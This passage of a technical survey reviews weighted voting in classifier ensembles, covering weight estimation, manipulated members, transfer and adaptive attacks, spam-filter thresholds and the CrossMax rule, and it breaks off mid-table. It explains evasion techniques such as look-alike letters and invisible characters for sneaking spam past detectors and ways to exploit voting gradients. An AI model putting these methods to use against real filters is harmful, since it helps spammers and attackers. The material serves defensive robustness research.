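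Many different weights lead to the same decisions, because a weight matters only through the groups of members that it allows to win. With four equal weak members there are just three possibilities, apart from ties:

| Strong member's weight, as a multiple of a weak member's | Accuracy, all honest | Accuracy, strong member always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 (includes the equal vote) | 78.6% | 47.5% |
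| Between 2 and 4 | 89.0% | 13.0% |
| Above 4 (includes the log-odds weight, at 5.4) | 90.0% | 0% |

In the middle row, the four weak members can outvote the strong one when they all agree. Allowing this lowers accuracy by one point when every member is honest.

### Estimating accuracy from a sample

In practice the operator tests member i on $m_i$ labelled inputs, counts $k_i$ correct answers and uses $k_i/m_i$ in place of $p_i$. These plug-in weights are noisy. With 100 test inputs, the strong member's weight of 2.20 has a standard error of about 0.33. A weak member's weight of 0.41 has a standard error of about 0.20, half the weight itself. A member that makes no mistakes on a small test gets an infinite weight.

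Berend and Kontorovich prove that plug-in weights work well with enough data. Their measure of a group's strength is

$$\Phi = \sum_i \left(p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) w_i$$

When the accuracies are known, the error of the optimal vote is at most exp(−Φ/2). The upper bound for plug-in weights approaches the same value as the test samples grow. The proof shows that the method is sound given enough test data, but it is a poor guide to how much data an operator needs. In the five-member example, Φ is 1.04 and the bound is 59%, although the true error is 10%. To get every estimated weight within 0.2 of its true value with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 24,600 test inputs for the strong member.

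For small samples they also analyse a cautious weight, $k_i/m_i - 1/2$, which stays finite and is usable even after a single test input. Its drawback is that it can never exceed one half, so it cannot take full advantage of a member that is almost always right. No single rule is best for every possible set of accuracies. A best rule does exist if the operator can state in advance how accuracies are distributed, in the form of a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The weight is then

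$$w_i = \log \frac{\alpha + k_i}{\beta + m_i - k_i}$$

This amounts to starting each member with α correct and β incorrect answers before the test. With α = β = 1, a member with nine correct answers out of ten gets a weight of 1.61 instead of 2.20, and one with ten out of ten gets 2.40 instead of infinity. After 1,000 inputs the adjustment hardly matters.

Berend and Kontorovich simulated groups of five members, averaging over 100,000 trials. In one experiment, they chose the members' accuracies to maximize the gap between the cautious weights and the optimal ones. The plug-in weights overtook the cautious ones at about 13 test inputs per member. In another experiment, they drew the accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and the plug-in weights needed about 60 inputs to overtake the cautious ones. The Bayesian weights were best throughout the second experiment, as expected when the assumed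 distribution is the true one. The accuracies of trained models are rarely spread evenly between 0 and 1, so neither 13 nor 60 is a safe minimum.

Sometimes there are no labels at all. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, study a judge that estimates each member's accuracy by how often the two agree. If the judge is right with probability $p_J$ and its errors are independent of the member's, it will agree with member i at a rate of

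$$p_J p_i + (1-p_J)(1-p_i)$$

An inaccurate judge pulls every member's estimated accuracy towards 50%. In their example, a judge with 60% accuracy gives a member with 90% accuracy a weight of 0.32 instead of 2.20. But it shrinks the other weights too, and the vote is still 89.8% accurate, compared with 90% under the optimal weights. This result depends on the judge's errors being independent of the members' errors. If the judge is another model trained on similar data, a member that shares its mistakes will look more accurate than it is.

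When there are several judges, Abramowitz and Mattei average their scores, which lets one judge dominate by giving an enormous score. Requiring each judge's scores to add up to the same total prevents this, and in simulations with ten judges and five members it reduced accuracy very little. Forbidding negative scores reduced accuracy more.

### What estimation errors cost

The table above suggests that small errors in the weights often don't change the decisions. If the operator knows that the weak members are 60% accurate, any estimate above 83.5% for the strong one produces the same decisions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, show that, in general, the vote's accuracy changes in steps as the estimate of a member's accuracy moves away from the true value.

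They also prove that, if the estimates are unbiased, the accuracy an operator calculates from them equals the vote's average accuracy. By "unbiased" they mean that the true accuracies of members estimated at 95%, for example, average 95%. In the ordinary sense, an estimate is unbiased if a member's score averages out to its true accuracy over repeated tests. Raw test scores are unbiased in the ordinary sense but can fail the theorem's condition badly. If an operator tests fifty similar models on 20 inputs each, many of those that score 95% or more will have exceeded their true accuracy by luck. Estimates adjusted with α and β satisfy the condition when the assumed distribution is right, which is a good reason to prefer them.

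Another theorem limits how much accuracy the operator loses by not knowing the members' true accuracies. If each true accuracy in the five-member example is within five points of its estimate, the average loss is at most 4.2 points. Numerical tests by Bai and colleagues suggest that the number of members has little effect on this loss, but both the theorem and the tests assume that members are independent.

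Overestimating a member seems to do more harm than underestimating one, though Bai and colleagues support this with numerical examples, not a proof. In the five-member group, underestimating the strong member so badly that it gets the same weight as the others lowers accuracy by 11.4 points. Overestimating one weak member's accuracy as 97% gives it more weight than the other four combined and lowers the group's accuracy by 30 points, to 60%.

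The two-class formula gives members that are right less than half the time a negative weight, which reverses their votes. Bai and colleagues ignore such members instead. A malicious member that knows its vote will be reversed can vote correctly to push the result toward the wrong class.

### Fixed weights and weights updated from feedback

Fixed weights come from one test and stay the same until the operator repeats it. If the correct answer becomes known after each query, the aggregator can update the weights continually. Much of the older work on this problem aims to do as well as the best single member. Liu and Etesami criticise this aim, citing EXP4, a standard algorithm that converges to the best member in hindsight. In the five-member jury example, matching the best member would give 70% accuracy instead of 83.7%.

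Liu and Etesami's weighted algorithm tries to learn the weights that make the vote most accurate. In each round, it estimates every member's accuracy from past answers and adds a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates. It calculates the weights that would be best if these optimistic estimates were true, takes the vote, and records which members were right. Liu and Etesami measure performance by regret, the total accuracy lost over all rounds compared with the best fixed weights. They prove that regret after $T$ rounds with $N$ members is at most a constant times $\sqrt{NT\log T}$, so the average loss per round goes to zero as $T$ grows. The proof requires a technical assumption about how the estimates vary, which held in every configuration they checked.

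On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they combined nine language models over at most 10,000 rounds. The learned weights reached 92.7% accuracy, which they calculated was the best possible. The regret was 587, meaning that learning led to about 587 more wrong answers than the best weights would have given. A general-purpose learning method called zooming had a regret of 3,443 and reached 60.4% accuracy. With five models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the learned weights reached 73.5% and zooming reached 69.4%.

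These comparisons don't establish that the more complicated calculation beats plug-in log-odds weights, which would be the natural baseline for yes-or-no questions. The algorithm also needs a score for every member in every round. The calculation covers every combination of right and wrong members, which means 512 combinations for nine members and about a million for twenty.

Updating helps when a member's accuracy changes, but an average over its entire history reacts slowly. Suppose the strong member in the earlier example has been right on 900 of 1,000 queries and an attacker then makes it always wrong. If the other weights stay the same, the four weak members can jointly overrule it only after 78 wrong answers, and the vote behaves like an equal-weight vote only after about 300. Using only the last 100 queries reduces these numbers to about 8 and 24 but makes the weights noisier. An attacker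 can also answer correctly until its weight is high, then answer wrongly only on the queries that matter.

### Who controls the number

Measured accuracy, stated confidence and data volume can all serve as weights, but different people control them.

| Basis of the weight | Who supplies it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | The operator, from a labelled test | The test is small or out of date, or the member behaves differently after it |
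| Stated confidence | The member, anew for each input | The member is overconfident or lies |
| Data volume | The member's owner | The owner exaggerates, or the data is plentiful but poor |

Of the three, only confidence varies with the input, so it can give a member more weight on the inputs it handles well. Confidence also cannot exceed 1, which limits a dishonest member's influence. With two classes, an honest member's top class has a probability of at least 0.5, so a member that always reports 1 gets at most twice the weight of an honest one. However, an altered input can make honest members give wrong predictions with high confidence.

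When weights depend on reported data volume, an owner can claim any number of training examples unless the operator sets a limit. If four owners each report 1,000 examples and a fifth falsely reports 5,000, the fifth holds 56% of the weight and decides every vote. Even an honest count measures accuracy only indirectly, and a test on a few hundred labelled inputs would usually be more informative. Weights based on such a test are harder to inflate, but a member that is manipulated after the test keeps the weight it earned before.

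### Weighted voting on traffic signs

Gao and colleagues tested weighted voting on altered images of traffic signs. They trained the image networks AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 on the same training set from GTSRB, a collection of images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They used half of the 12,630 test images to set the weights and the other half to compare the voting rules.

The weights depend on how dangerous a member's mistakes are. Gao and colleagues scored each possible confusion 0, 1 or 10. Mistaking a speed limit of 30 for 80, for example, scores 10, because the car may speed up dangerously. A member's risk is its average score per image, and its weight is inversely proportional to that risk. This gave AlexNet a weight of 0.126, VGG16 0.301 and EfficientNetB0 0.573. For comparison, they also prompted GPT-4o for weights based on the same data and got 0.206, 0.375 and 0.419.

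They altered the images with two attacks. FGSM takes one step in the direction that most increases a network's error, while PGD takes several smaller steps, ten in this case, and is much stronger. The results for the smaller of the two attack limits, 0.03, were as follows:

| Rule | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Most dangerous errors under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
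| Majority vote | 97.89% | 97.66% | 61.74% | 338 |
| Weighted vote, risk weights | 98.16% | 97.82% | 60.74% | 62 |
| Weighted vote, GPT-4o weights | 98.29% | 98.10% | 60.90% | 63 |
| Averaging | 98.34% | 98.07% | 61.85% | 66 |
| Weighted averaging, risk weights | 98.35% | 98.15% | 62.20% | 48 |
| Weighted averaging, GPT-4o weights | 98.61% | 98.40% | 62.36% | 58 |

With risk weights, EfficientNetB0 holds more than half the total weight and decides every result of the weighted vote. On clean images, the weighted vote and EfficientNetB0 alone have identical accuracy and error counts. Log-odds weights calculated from the accuracies on the weight-setting half would have avoided this by giving EfficientNetB0 about 39% of the total, so that any two members in agreement would win.

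GPT-4o's weights also let any two members that agree outvote the third. The weighted vote therefore differs from the majority vote only when all three members disagree. It then follows EfficientNetB0, while the majority vote falls back on AlexNet, the least accurate member. This difference explains why the weighted vote makes 63 dangerous errors under PGD and the majority vote makes 338. An operator could remove most of those extra errors without weights by changing how the majority vote handles a three-way split.

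Gao and colleagues conclude that voting makes the system much more robust, but they compare the group with AlexNet alone, which scored 46.90% under PGD. EfficientNetB0 scored 55.47% when they tested it alone. The weighted vote, which should give the same answers as EfficientNetB0, scored 60.74%, so the altered images in the two tests were probably different. They do not specify whose gradients they used to attack the group. If 60.74% is EfficientNetB0's accuracy on the images the group received, weighted averaging improved on it by only about 1.5 points. It did reduce dangerous errors from 62 to 48. On ArTS, a set of Arabic traffic signs, weighted averaging again scored higher than plain averaging under PGD, at 93.07% against 92.10%.

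The evidence therefore slightly favours weighted averaging over the other rules for three networks trained on the same data. Every rule still failed on more than a third of the German signs under the stronger attack.

### A procedure for setting weights

Setting the weights starts with held-out labelled inputs, as in the earlier checks. If the members belong to different owners, the test inputs should be secret and mixed with ordinary queries, so that a member cannot give good predictions only during tests. One part of the data is used to set the weights and another to compare the weighted vote with an equal one. Unless the weighted vote is clearly better on the second part, the equal vote is preferable because it has fewer numbers to maintain and no dominant member.

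When data is scarce, it is better to shrink the weights towards equality by giving every member the same imaginary record before the test, centred on the group's average accuracy. In the five-member example, the average is 66%, so a record worth ten answers has α = 6.6 and β = 3.4. If the strong member then gets nine out of ten right and each weak member gets six, the weights are 1.27 and 0.53, and the four weak members outvote the strong one when they agree. If 100 test inputs show the same accuracies, the weights are 1.98 and 0.43, and the strong member's vote wins even when all four weak members vote against it.

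The next step is to cap the largest weight. For votes on labels, a sensible minimum is to keep every member below half the total, since the others can never outvote a member that holds half. Weighted averaging needs a lower cap. With two classes, a member with 45% of the weight that gives one class a probability of 1 will override the rest of the group if they give the other class 0.6.

How far to go below that minimum depends on how likely a takeover is. In the example, if the strong member is always wrong once taken over, the uncapped weight has the best average accuracy when the chance of a takeover is below about 7%. Between 7% and 23%, the best rule lets the four weak members overrule the strong one when they agree, and above 23% an equal vote is best. The log-odds formula gives the same thresholds if the operator first multiplies the strong member's accuracy by the chance that it is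 still honest. An operator who cares more about the worst case than the average should set a lower cap.

The operator should repeat the test whenever a member is retrained, a member joins or leaves, or the mix of queries changes. A few hundred fresh labels are enough to catch a large change. For example, a member with 90% accuracy should get about 180 of 200 inputs right, and a score of 165 would be more than three standard deviations below that. The operator should then lower that member's weight to the level of the others or below until the cause is found.

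## Measuring accuracy and robustness to altered inputs together

In the traffic-sign experiment, where all the members had learned from the same images, changing the voting rule made little difference to accuracy under attack. The choice of rule can matter more when members react differently to the same alteration, and training each member on different data is one way to achieve this. Such training usually lowers clean accuracy, so an operator has to measure clean and robust accuracy on the same system.

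### Why an alteration fools some members and not others

In a transfer attack, the attacker looks for the change that most increases the loss of a substitute model. The loss is a measure of error, typically minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Its gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input increases the loss fastest. Let ĝ be the substitute's gradient and g the member's. If ε limits the length of the change, the attacker's best small step is $\varepsilon\,\hat g/\|\hat g\|$, and it raises the member's loss by about

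$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|} = \varepsilon\, S\, \|g\|, \qquad S = \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|\,\|g\|}$$

S is the gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a member gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, a loss of 0.105, and ε‖g‖ is 1. An attacker who has the member's own gradient raises the loss to 1.105, and the probability drops to 0.33. An attacker who uses a substitute with a similarity of 0.1 raises the loss only to 0.205, and the probability drops to 0.81.

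Andreina and colleagues use this derivation to argue that attacks transfer less when members are varied. But the derivation is a linear approximation, and it predicts far too little transfer. In their most varied groups, the average similarity to the substitutes was between 0.020 and 0.029, which should leave the attacker with 2% or 3% of the full effect. The attacks still changed between 27% and 34% of predictions. Strong transfer attacks take many steps and search for changes that work on several substitutes at once, which a comparison of gradients at the unaltered image doesn't capture. Gradient similarity helps explain why members can react differently, but testing robustness still requires an actual attack.

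*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (Adam and Speciel, 2020) uses geometry to estimate how many small input changes harm all members of an ensemble together. Half of all small changes lower a single model's confidence in the correct class. For two models whose gradients form an angle φ, the share that lowers both models' confidence is (π − φ)/2π, which is a half if the gradients are identical, a quarter if they are at right angles and zero if they are opposite. With n gradients at right angles to one another, the share is 1/2ⁿ, or 12.5% for three members and 0.8% for seven. Adam and Speciel expect independently trained networks to come close to this.

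However, attackers choose their directions deliberately. If the members' gradients are equally long and at right angles, a step along the sum of m of them affects each of those m members 1/√m as strongly as an equally long step along that member's own gradient. To win a two-class plurality vote, an attacker needs two of three members, each pushed at 71% of full strength, or four of seven, each pushed at 50%. Diversity therefore hinders an attacker who knows the gradients much less than one would expect from 1/2ⁿ.

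Adam and Speciel tested the idea on groups of three networks that classified small pictures of digits or clothing. Groups with fewer shared directions tended to resist attacks better, but PGD with a larger limit often succeeded against all of them. The test was lenient because it counted an attack as successful only if all three members gave the same wrong class, although two are enough to win a plurality vote. Adam and Speciel also warn that useless groups can score well on their measure. If each member gives one fixed class for every input, and each member's class is different, no alteration can make them all give the same wrong class.

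### Three, five or seven members on split data

Andreina and colleagues divided the training images of CIFAR-10 or FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes) among three, five or seven members, without overlap. Each member used its own data to tune the learning rate (the size of training steps), momentum (how much earlier steps carry forward) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Tuning took two rounds of up to 100 trials, and the final training took 200 passes over the data. In some groups, the members also used randomly chosen architectures, optimizers or learning-rate schedules. The baseline was a conventional ensemble whose members were each trained on the full training set, using public code.

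The attacker altered each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images within 8/255, once with each of three attacks: Common Weakness, the main one, and its variants SAM and CSE. Common Weakness uses several substitute models and favours changes for which the models' gradients agree and their losses are flat, because such changes transfer better. Each figure below is an average over five runs, each with a different starting architecture, optimizer and schedule. The cells show clean accuracy, then robust accuracy averaged over the three attacks.

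| CIFAR-10 group, combined by averaging | 3 members | 5 members | 7 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, full data for each member | 88% / 31% | 94% / 35% | 94% / 37% |
| Split data, independent tuning | 87% / 60% | 84% / 70% | 81% / 74% |
| The same, with varied architectures, optimizers and schedules | 85% / 66% | 85% / 67% | 82% / 73% |

The split groups had roughly twice the baseline's robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy was one to three points lower than the baseline's with three members, and 12 or 13 points lower with seven. The baseline became more accurate as it grew, while the split groups lost accuracy because each member's share of the data shrank from a third to a seventh.

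The comparison of voting rules covers only the groups with varied optimizers:

| Rule | 3 members | 5 members | 7 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 86% / 64% | 83% / 70% | 80% / 76% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 85% / 63% | 83% / 70% | 79% / 75% |
| Plurality | 83% / 62% | 82% / 69% | 78% / 75% |

Averaging is at least as good as the other rules in every column. It beats plurality in clean accuracy by the most with three members, probably because plurality ties when all three predict different classes. Most of the 95% confidence intervals extend two to five points on either side, so they are wider than nearly all the differences between rules.

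Andreina and colleagues also divided CIFAR-10 unevenly, giving members different proportions of each class. Clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points with three members and 2.6 with seven, and robust accuracy hardly changed. A regression estimated the effect of the uneven division on robust accuracy at 0.4 points, with an interval from −4.3 to 5.1, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. The division was also fairly mild. The most uneven division that Allouah and colleagues tested left the vote not much better than guessing, and robustness would be worth little at that accuracy.

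### Finding the combinations that no other beats

An operator can plot each candidate's clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and its robust accuracy on the vertical axis. The operator then discards any candidate if another is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier, where moving from one point to another improves one measure but lowers the other.

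In the table of rules, the frontier consists of averaging with three, five and seven members, and the confidence-weighted vote with five members ties with averaging at this level of rounding. The number of members matters more here than the rule. The frontier for all the CIFAR-10 averages, which also include groups that vary one or two design choices, has seven points:

| Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Group |
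|---|---|---|
| 94% | 37% | Baseline, 7 members |
| 87% | 62% | Varied architectures and optimizers, 3 members |
| 86% | 64% | Varied optimizers, 3 members |
| 85% | 71% | Varied architectures and schedules, 5 members |
| 84% | 72% | Varied architectures, 5 members |
| 82% | 76% | Varied architectures, 7 members |
| 79% | 77% | Varied architectures and optimizers, 7 members |

Two of the averaging results on the frontier for voting rules alone, 83%/70% and 80%/76%, no longer appear because groups with varied architectures did better. The intervals are so wide that another five runs could easily change the order again. The last step on the frontier, which gives up three points of clean accuracy for one point of robust accuracy, is therefore unreliable.

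Andreina and colleagues recommend an operating point with 87% clean and 71% robust accuracy. None of their five-run averages reaches it, and the highest average robust accuracy at 87% clean accuracy is 62%. The recommended point probably comes from a single run, as does their reported maximum robust accuracy of 83%, since no average exceeds 77%. Choosing the best of many runs on the same data used to evaluate them produces a frontier that a new system is unlikely to match.

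To choose between points, it helps to estimate what fraction of queries an attacker will alter. Moving from the seven-member baseline to the group at 85%/71% lowers accuracy by nine percentage points on unaltered images and raises it by 34 on altered ones. The two groups are equally accurate overall when 9/(9 + 34), or 21%, of the queries are altered. Below that, the baseline is more accurate. This calculation treats all queries as equally important, but an attacker will probably target the important ones.

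### Stable mistakes in the robustness figures

The break-even share depends on how robust accuracy is measured. Here, robust accuracy counts predictions that the attack leaves unchanged, even if they are wrong. If clean accuracy is C and reported robust accuracy is R, the share of images whose predictions are both correct and unchanged lies between C + R − 1 and the smaller of C and R.

| Group | Reported clean / robust | Correct and unchanged |
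|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 3 members | 88% / 31% | 19–31% |
| Split data, independent tuning, 3 members | 87% / 60% | 47–60% |
| Baseline, 7 members | 94% / 37% | 31–37% |
| Split data, independent tuning, 7 members | 81% / 74% | 55–74% |

Even under the least favourable reading, the split group beats the baseline by at least 16 points with three members and at least 18 with seven. The definition therefore cannot account for the main result, but it does affect finer comparisons. For averaging in the groups with varied optimizers, the range is 50–64% with three members and 56–76% with seven. These ranges overlap, so the reported rise from 64% to 76% doesn't prove that the larger group is right more often under attack. The break-even share of altered queries also becomes a range of 18–32% instead of a single value of 21%.

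Counting the images that the system classifies correctly both before and after the attack would settle this, and it needs no additional computation.

### What the regression found

Andreina and colleagues fitted a linear regression to robust accuracy across their CIFAR-10 groups. In percentage points, and without the terms for varied architectures, optimizers and schedules, it is

$$\widehat{R} = 20.6 + 2.9\,n + 34.5\,T - 1.2\,P - 0.5\,W$$

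where n is the number of members and T is 1 for groups with independent tuning. P is 1 for plurality, W is 1 for confidence weighting, and both are 0 for averaging. The omitted terms are each below one point and not statistically significant. The full regression accounts for 87% of the variation in robust accuracy.

The differences between rules were not significant either. For plurality compared with averaging, the p-value was 0.086 and the 95% interval ran from −2.5 to 0.2 points, so averaging may be slightly better or there may be no difference. For confidence weighting, the p-value was 0.50. The averaging results match those reported elsewhere for the groups with varied optimizers, which suggests that all three rules combined the same members' outputs. If so, a paired comparison, image by image, might have shown whether the rules differ, because it would remove the variation between groups,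 which is much larger than the variation between rules.

On FashionMNIST the differences were significant but small, at 0.6 points against plurality and 0.5 against confidence weighting. Robust accuracy varied much less there, so the regression could detect smaller effects. The attacks hardly worked on this dataset, where a three-member baseline has a fitted robust accuracy of 94.9%, compared with about 29% on CIFAR-10. With so little room for improvement, independent tuning added only 0.3 points (p = 0.47) and each additional member added another 0.3. The 34.5-point gain on CIFAR-10 therefore does not predict what an operator would gain on other data.

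### Was it the tuning?

Andreina and colleagues attribute the 34.5 points to independent tuning, but every group with split data also had independent tuning, and the baseline had neither. Their design therefore can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of splitting the data. That would have required testing members tuned independently on the full data and members sharing one setting on split data. The baseline also used different training code, which may have contributed to the gap.

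Andreina and colleagues describe the baseline inconsistently. In the conference version, they write that members had separate subsets in all scenarios, but in the longer version, they write that each baseline member had the complete dataset. The results fit the longer version better, since the baseline reaches 94% clean accuracy with seven members, while groups of seven that split the data reach about 80%.

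Zimmer and Karame (2025) found in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* that lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%. The improvement appeared in single models as well as in ensembles and distributed groups. This suggests that the settings themselves may matter more than differences in settings between members. If so, an operator could get some of the benefit without splitting any data.

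Zimmer and Karame explain the result by smoothness, meaning how slowly the gradient changes as the input changes. Low learning rates produce less smooth models, whose gradients align poorly with those of the smooth substitutes that attackers typically use. Zimmer and Karame support this explanation with an upper limit on the probability that an attack transfers, but the limit supports it less than they claim. A less smooth target raises the limit unless gradient similarity falls enough to compensate, so the case for low learning rates depends on the experiments.

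The same change can make other attacks easier. In a query attack, the attacker sends many inputs to the system and uses its answers to find an alteration that works. Zimmer and Karame found that a higher learning rate improved robustness to these attacks by up to 28%. Members that became less smooth through tuning may therefore resist transferred images but be easier to attack through queries. Andreina and colleagues measured only transfer attacks. Zimmer and Karame found settings that improved robustness to both kinds of attack, and distributed groups offered the best compromise.

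Some of the apparent benefit of a larger vote may come from training each member on less data. Each added member is associated with a gain of 2.9 points in robust accuracy, but when the data is split, adding a member also leaves every member with less of it. In the baseline, where the data did not shrink, going from three members to seven added six points, or 1.5 per member. In the groups with split data and independent tuning, it added 14 points, or 3.5 per member. Andreina and colleagues also found that individual members' gradients became less similar to the substitutes' as the groups grew. Smaller training sets could explain this, since adding voters does not itself change a member's gradient.

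The attacker's substitute models could matter as much as either explanation. Andreina and colleagues do not name them. If the attacker trained them in a standard way on the full dataset, they would resemble the baseline members more than the members that were each tuned on a seventh of it. Part of the measured gain would then disappear against an attacker who imitated the split training. Such an attacker may not need much data. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li et al., 2023) considers participants who behave normally during joint training and later train a substitute on their own data. With 3% of the clients' data, the attack had a success rate of over 80%. The target was a single federated model, so the figure doesn't apply directly to a vote, but the owner of a voting member could also use their own data to train a substitute.

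Li et al. also found that federated models resisted these attacks better than centrally trained models with the same clean accuracy. They attribute this to training on separate data and averaging the updates. This gives some support for splitting data, although federated training averages parameters rather than taking a vote.

An operator should therefore treat the 34.5 points as the combined effect of split data, tuning and a different training method, measured against one unknown set of substitutes. The small advantage of averaging was also measured only under attacks that made no use of the voting rule, with all members reporting honestly. Plain averaging did badly against manipulated members in the experiments by Dhasade and colleagues.

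### How many votes should trigger an alarm

In a filter with two classes, the operator can also choose how many votes it takes to flag an input. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared three thresholds for detecting spam text messages. "Minority" flags a message if at least one detector does, "majority" requires more than half, and "consensus" requires all of them.

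They trained seven detectors, from simple word-count classifiers to the language model BERT, and then altered spam messages to evade them. Some changes were visible, such as a space inside a suspicious word. Others were hidden, such as invisible characters and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. Test messages with both kinds of hidden change arrived intact on real phones. The table shows the share of spam that each rule caught.

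| Detectors and rule | Votes needed | Unaltered | Extra spaces | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, minority | 1 | 99.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 83.4% |
| 3, majority | 2 | 99.2% | 80.1% | 76.8% | 45.4% |
| 3, consensus | 3 | 90.8% | 43.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |
| 7, minority | 1 | 99.7% | 96.9% | 96.2% | 85.0% |
| 7, majority | 4 | 89.0% | 32.9% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| 7, consensus | 7 | 51.0% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 2.0% |

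A spammer has to fool every detector under the minority rule but only one under consensus. The majority rule got worse with seven detectors because each of the four added ones caught less than half of the altered spam, and a majority required at least one of them in addition to the three stronger detectors.

The ranking would reverse for an attacker who wants the filter to block a legitimate message. That attacker needs to fool only one detector under the minority rule but all of them under consensus. Salman and colleagues altered only spam, so their results measure robustness only against attackers trying to get spam through. A filter that flagged everything would score 100% in every column of the table, so detection rates under attack must be reported alongside false alarm rates.

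Under the minority rule, the three-detector group flagged 2.86% of legitimate messages and the seven-detector group flagged 11.36%. The second figure is inconsistent with the detectors' individual results. A legitimate message triggers a false alarm only if at least one detector flags it, so the group's rate cannot exceed the sum of the individual rates, which is 6.38%. An extra detector can only add flags, so the rate cannot fall as the group grows, but it can rise quickly. In a group of published detectors, it went from 0.82% with three detectors to 13.80% with five, one of which flagged 13.02% of legitimate messages by itself.

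Salman and colleagues recommend majority or consensus voting for banking messages and one-time passcodes, where blocking a legitimate message does the most harm. They describe the false-alarm rates as often near zero but report no measurements. For the group of three, the models' individual false-alarm rates support this description. A majority can wrongly flag a legitimate message only if BERT or fastText does, and their rates are 0.30% and 0.34%, so this can happen on at most 0.64% of legitimate messages.

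### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Suppose that a missed spam message costs $c_m$ and a false alarm $c_f$. If the system has a calibrated probability that a message is spam, it should flag the message when that probability exceeds

$$\frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold for blocking a message is 50%. If blocking a passcode is 19 times as harmful as letting a spam message through, the threshold rises to 95%. When only votes are available, the operator can instead count both kinds of error at each threshold.

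When the three-detector group filters 10,000 messages, 1,000 of them spam, the minority rule blocks about 257 legitimate messages and the majority rule at most 58, a difference of at least about 200 false alarms. If none of the spam is altered, the minority rule catches only five more spam messages than the majority rule. If all the spam contains look-alike letters, it catches 380 more. If a false alarm and a missed spam message are equally harmful, the minority rule is worth using only when at least half to two thirds of the spam has been altered in this way. If a false alarm is more than about twice as harmful as a missed spam message, the majority rule is better even when all the spam has been altered.

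Whether the minority rule is worth using also depends on the share of messages that are spam. Salman and colleagues cite figures between 13% and 35%. At 35%, with every spam message altered, the rule is worth using until a false alarm is seven to nine times as bad as a missed spam message.

Salman and colleagues suggest five or seven detectors under the minority rule for channels with a lot of marketing, but their figures don't support this. In the same 10,000 messages, with every spam message containing look-alike letters, seven detectors catch 16 more than three do and raise 765 more false alarms. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 6.38%, the highest rate consistent with the individual results, seven detectors would raise more than 300 extra false alarms. Requiring two or three votes out of seven might be a better compromise, but they tested only one, four and seven.

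The comparison should also include a single detector. After training on examples of all the attacks, BERT alone caught 99.5% of spam with look-alike letters and 94.6% with invisible characters, with a false-alarm rate of 0.82%. These detection rates may be too high, because Salman and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the training examples came from the training set or the test set. The vote was more useful against attacks that BERT had not been trained on. When trained only on inserted letters and invisible characters, BERT caught 79.7% of spam with look-alike letters. Combining this version with two other detectors under the minority rule raised the detection rate to 88.6%, with false alarms on 2.94% of legitimate messages.

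## Checking robustness claims with attacks that know the voting rule

The transfer attacks on split-data groups did not use the voting rule. An adaptive attack uses the rule, and may fool a system that resists standard attacks. Some rules make standard attacks fail because they give the attacker no useful gradient, without making the system harder to fool.

### How a rule can hide its weak points

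Suppose there are two classes, and three members assign probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.95 to the correct one. Under plurality, the correct class gets all three votes, and it still does if a tiny change to the input lowers the first probability to 0.549. The gradient of the vote count is zero here and at almost every other input, so an attack such as PGD has no direction to follow. Yet a slightly larger change might lower the first two probabilities to 0.49 and reverse the result.

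The average starts at 0.70 and responds to any small change in any member, so an attacker can use its gradient as a guide while checking the plurality result. When the members are at 0.49, 0.49 and 0.95, the vote is wrong, although the average is still 0.64 and averaging would still be right.

Sorting causes a milder version of the same problem. The median is the second member's score, 0.60, so the gradient comes only from that member. Once that score falls below 0.55, the first member's score becomes the median and the gradient switches to the first member. An attack that follows the median's gradient therefore works on one member at a time and may undo its earlier progress.

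Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that altered inputs exist nearby but the gradient doesn't point towards them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists three causes: operations with no usable derivative, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode. Individual members can also mask gradients, whatever the voting rule. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), classifiers of marks on ballot papers often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and rounding in the computer's arithmetic then reduced the gradient to zero. In a vote, such a member would contribute nothing to the gradient of the average, so the attacker would do better to use that member's raw scores.

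### CrossMax

CrossMax is a voting rule that Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, designed to resist altered inputs. It takes the members' raw scores and works in three steps:

1. From each member's scores, subtract that member's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any member now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the k-th highest of the remaining scores. The class with the largest result wins.

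For separately trained models of similar quality, Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the median in the third step. They designed the rule this way because averaging raw scores lets an attacker win by concentrating on one member. They compare their rule to a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a very high bid has less effect on the price. The first subtraction stops one member from dominating, and the second favours a class that does consistently well across members. They also expected the attacker to struggle because the member supplying the k-th highest score keeps changing during the attack.

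Here is the rule applied to three members, the third of which strongly favours the wrong class, B:

| Member | Raw scores for A, B, C | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −2 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
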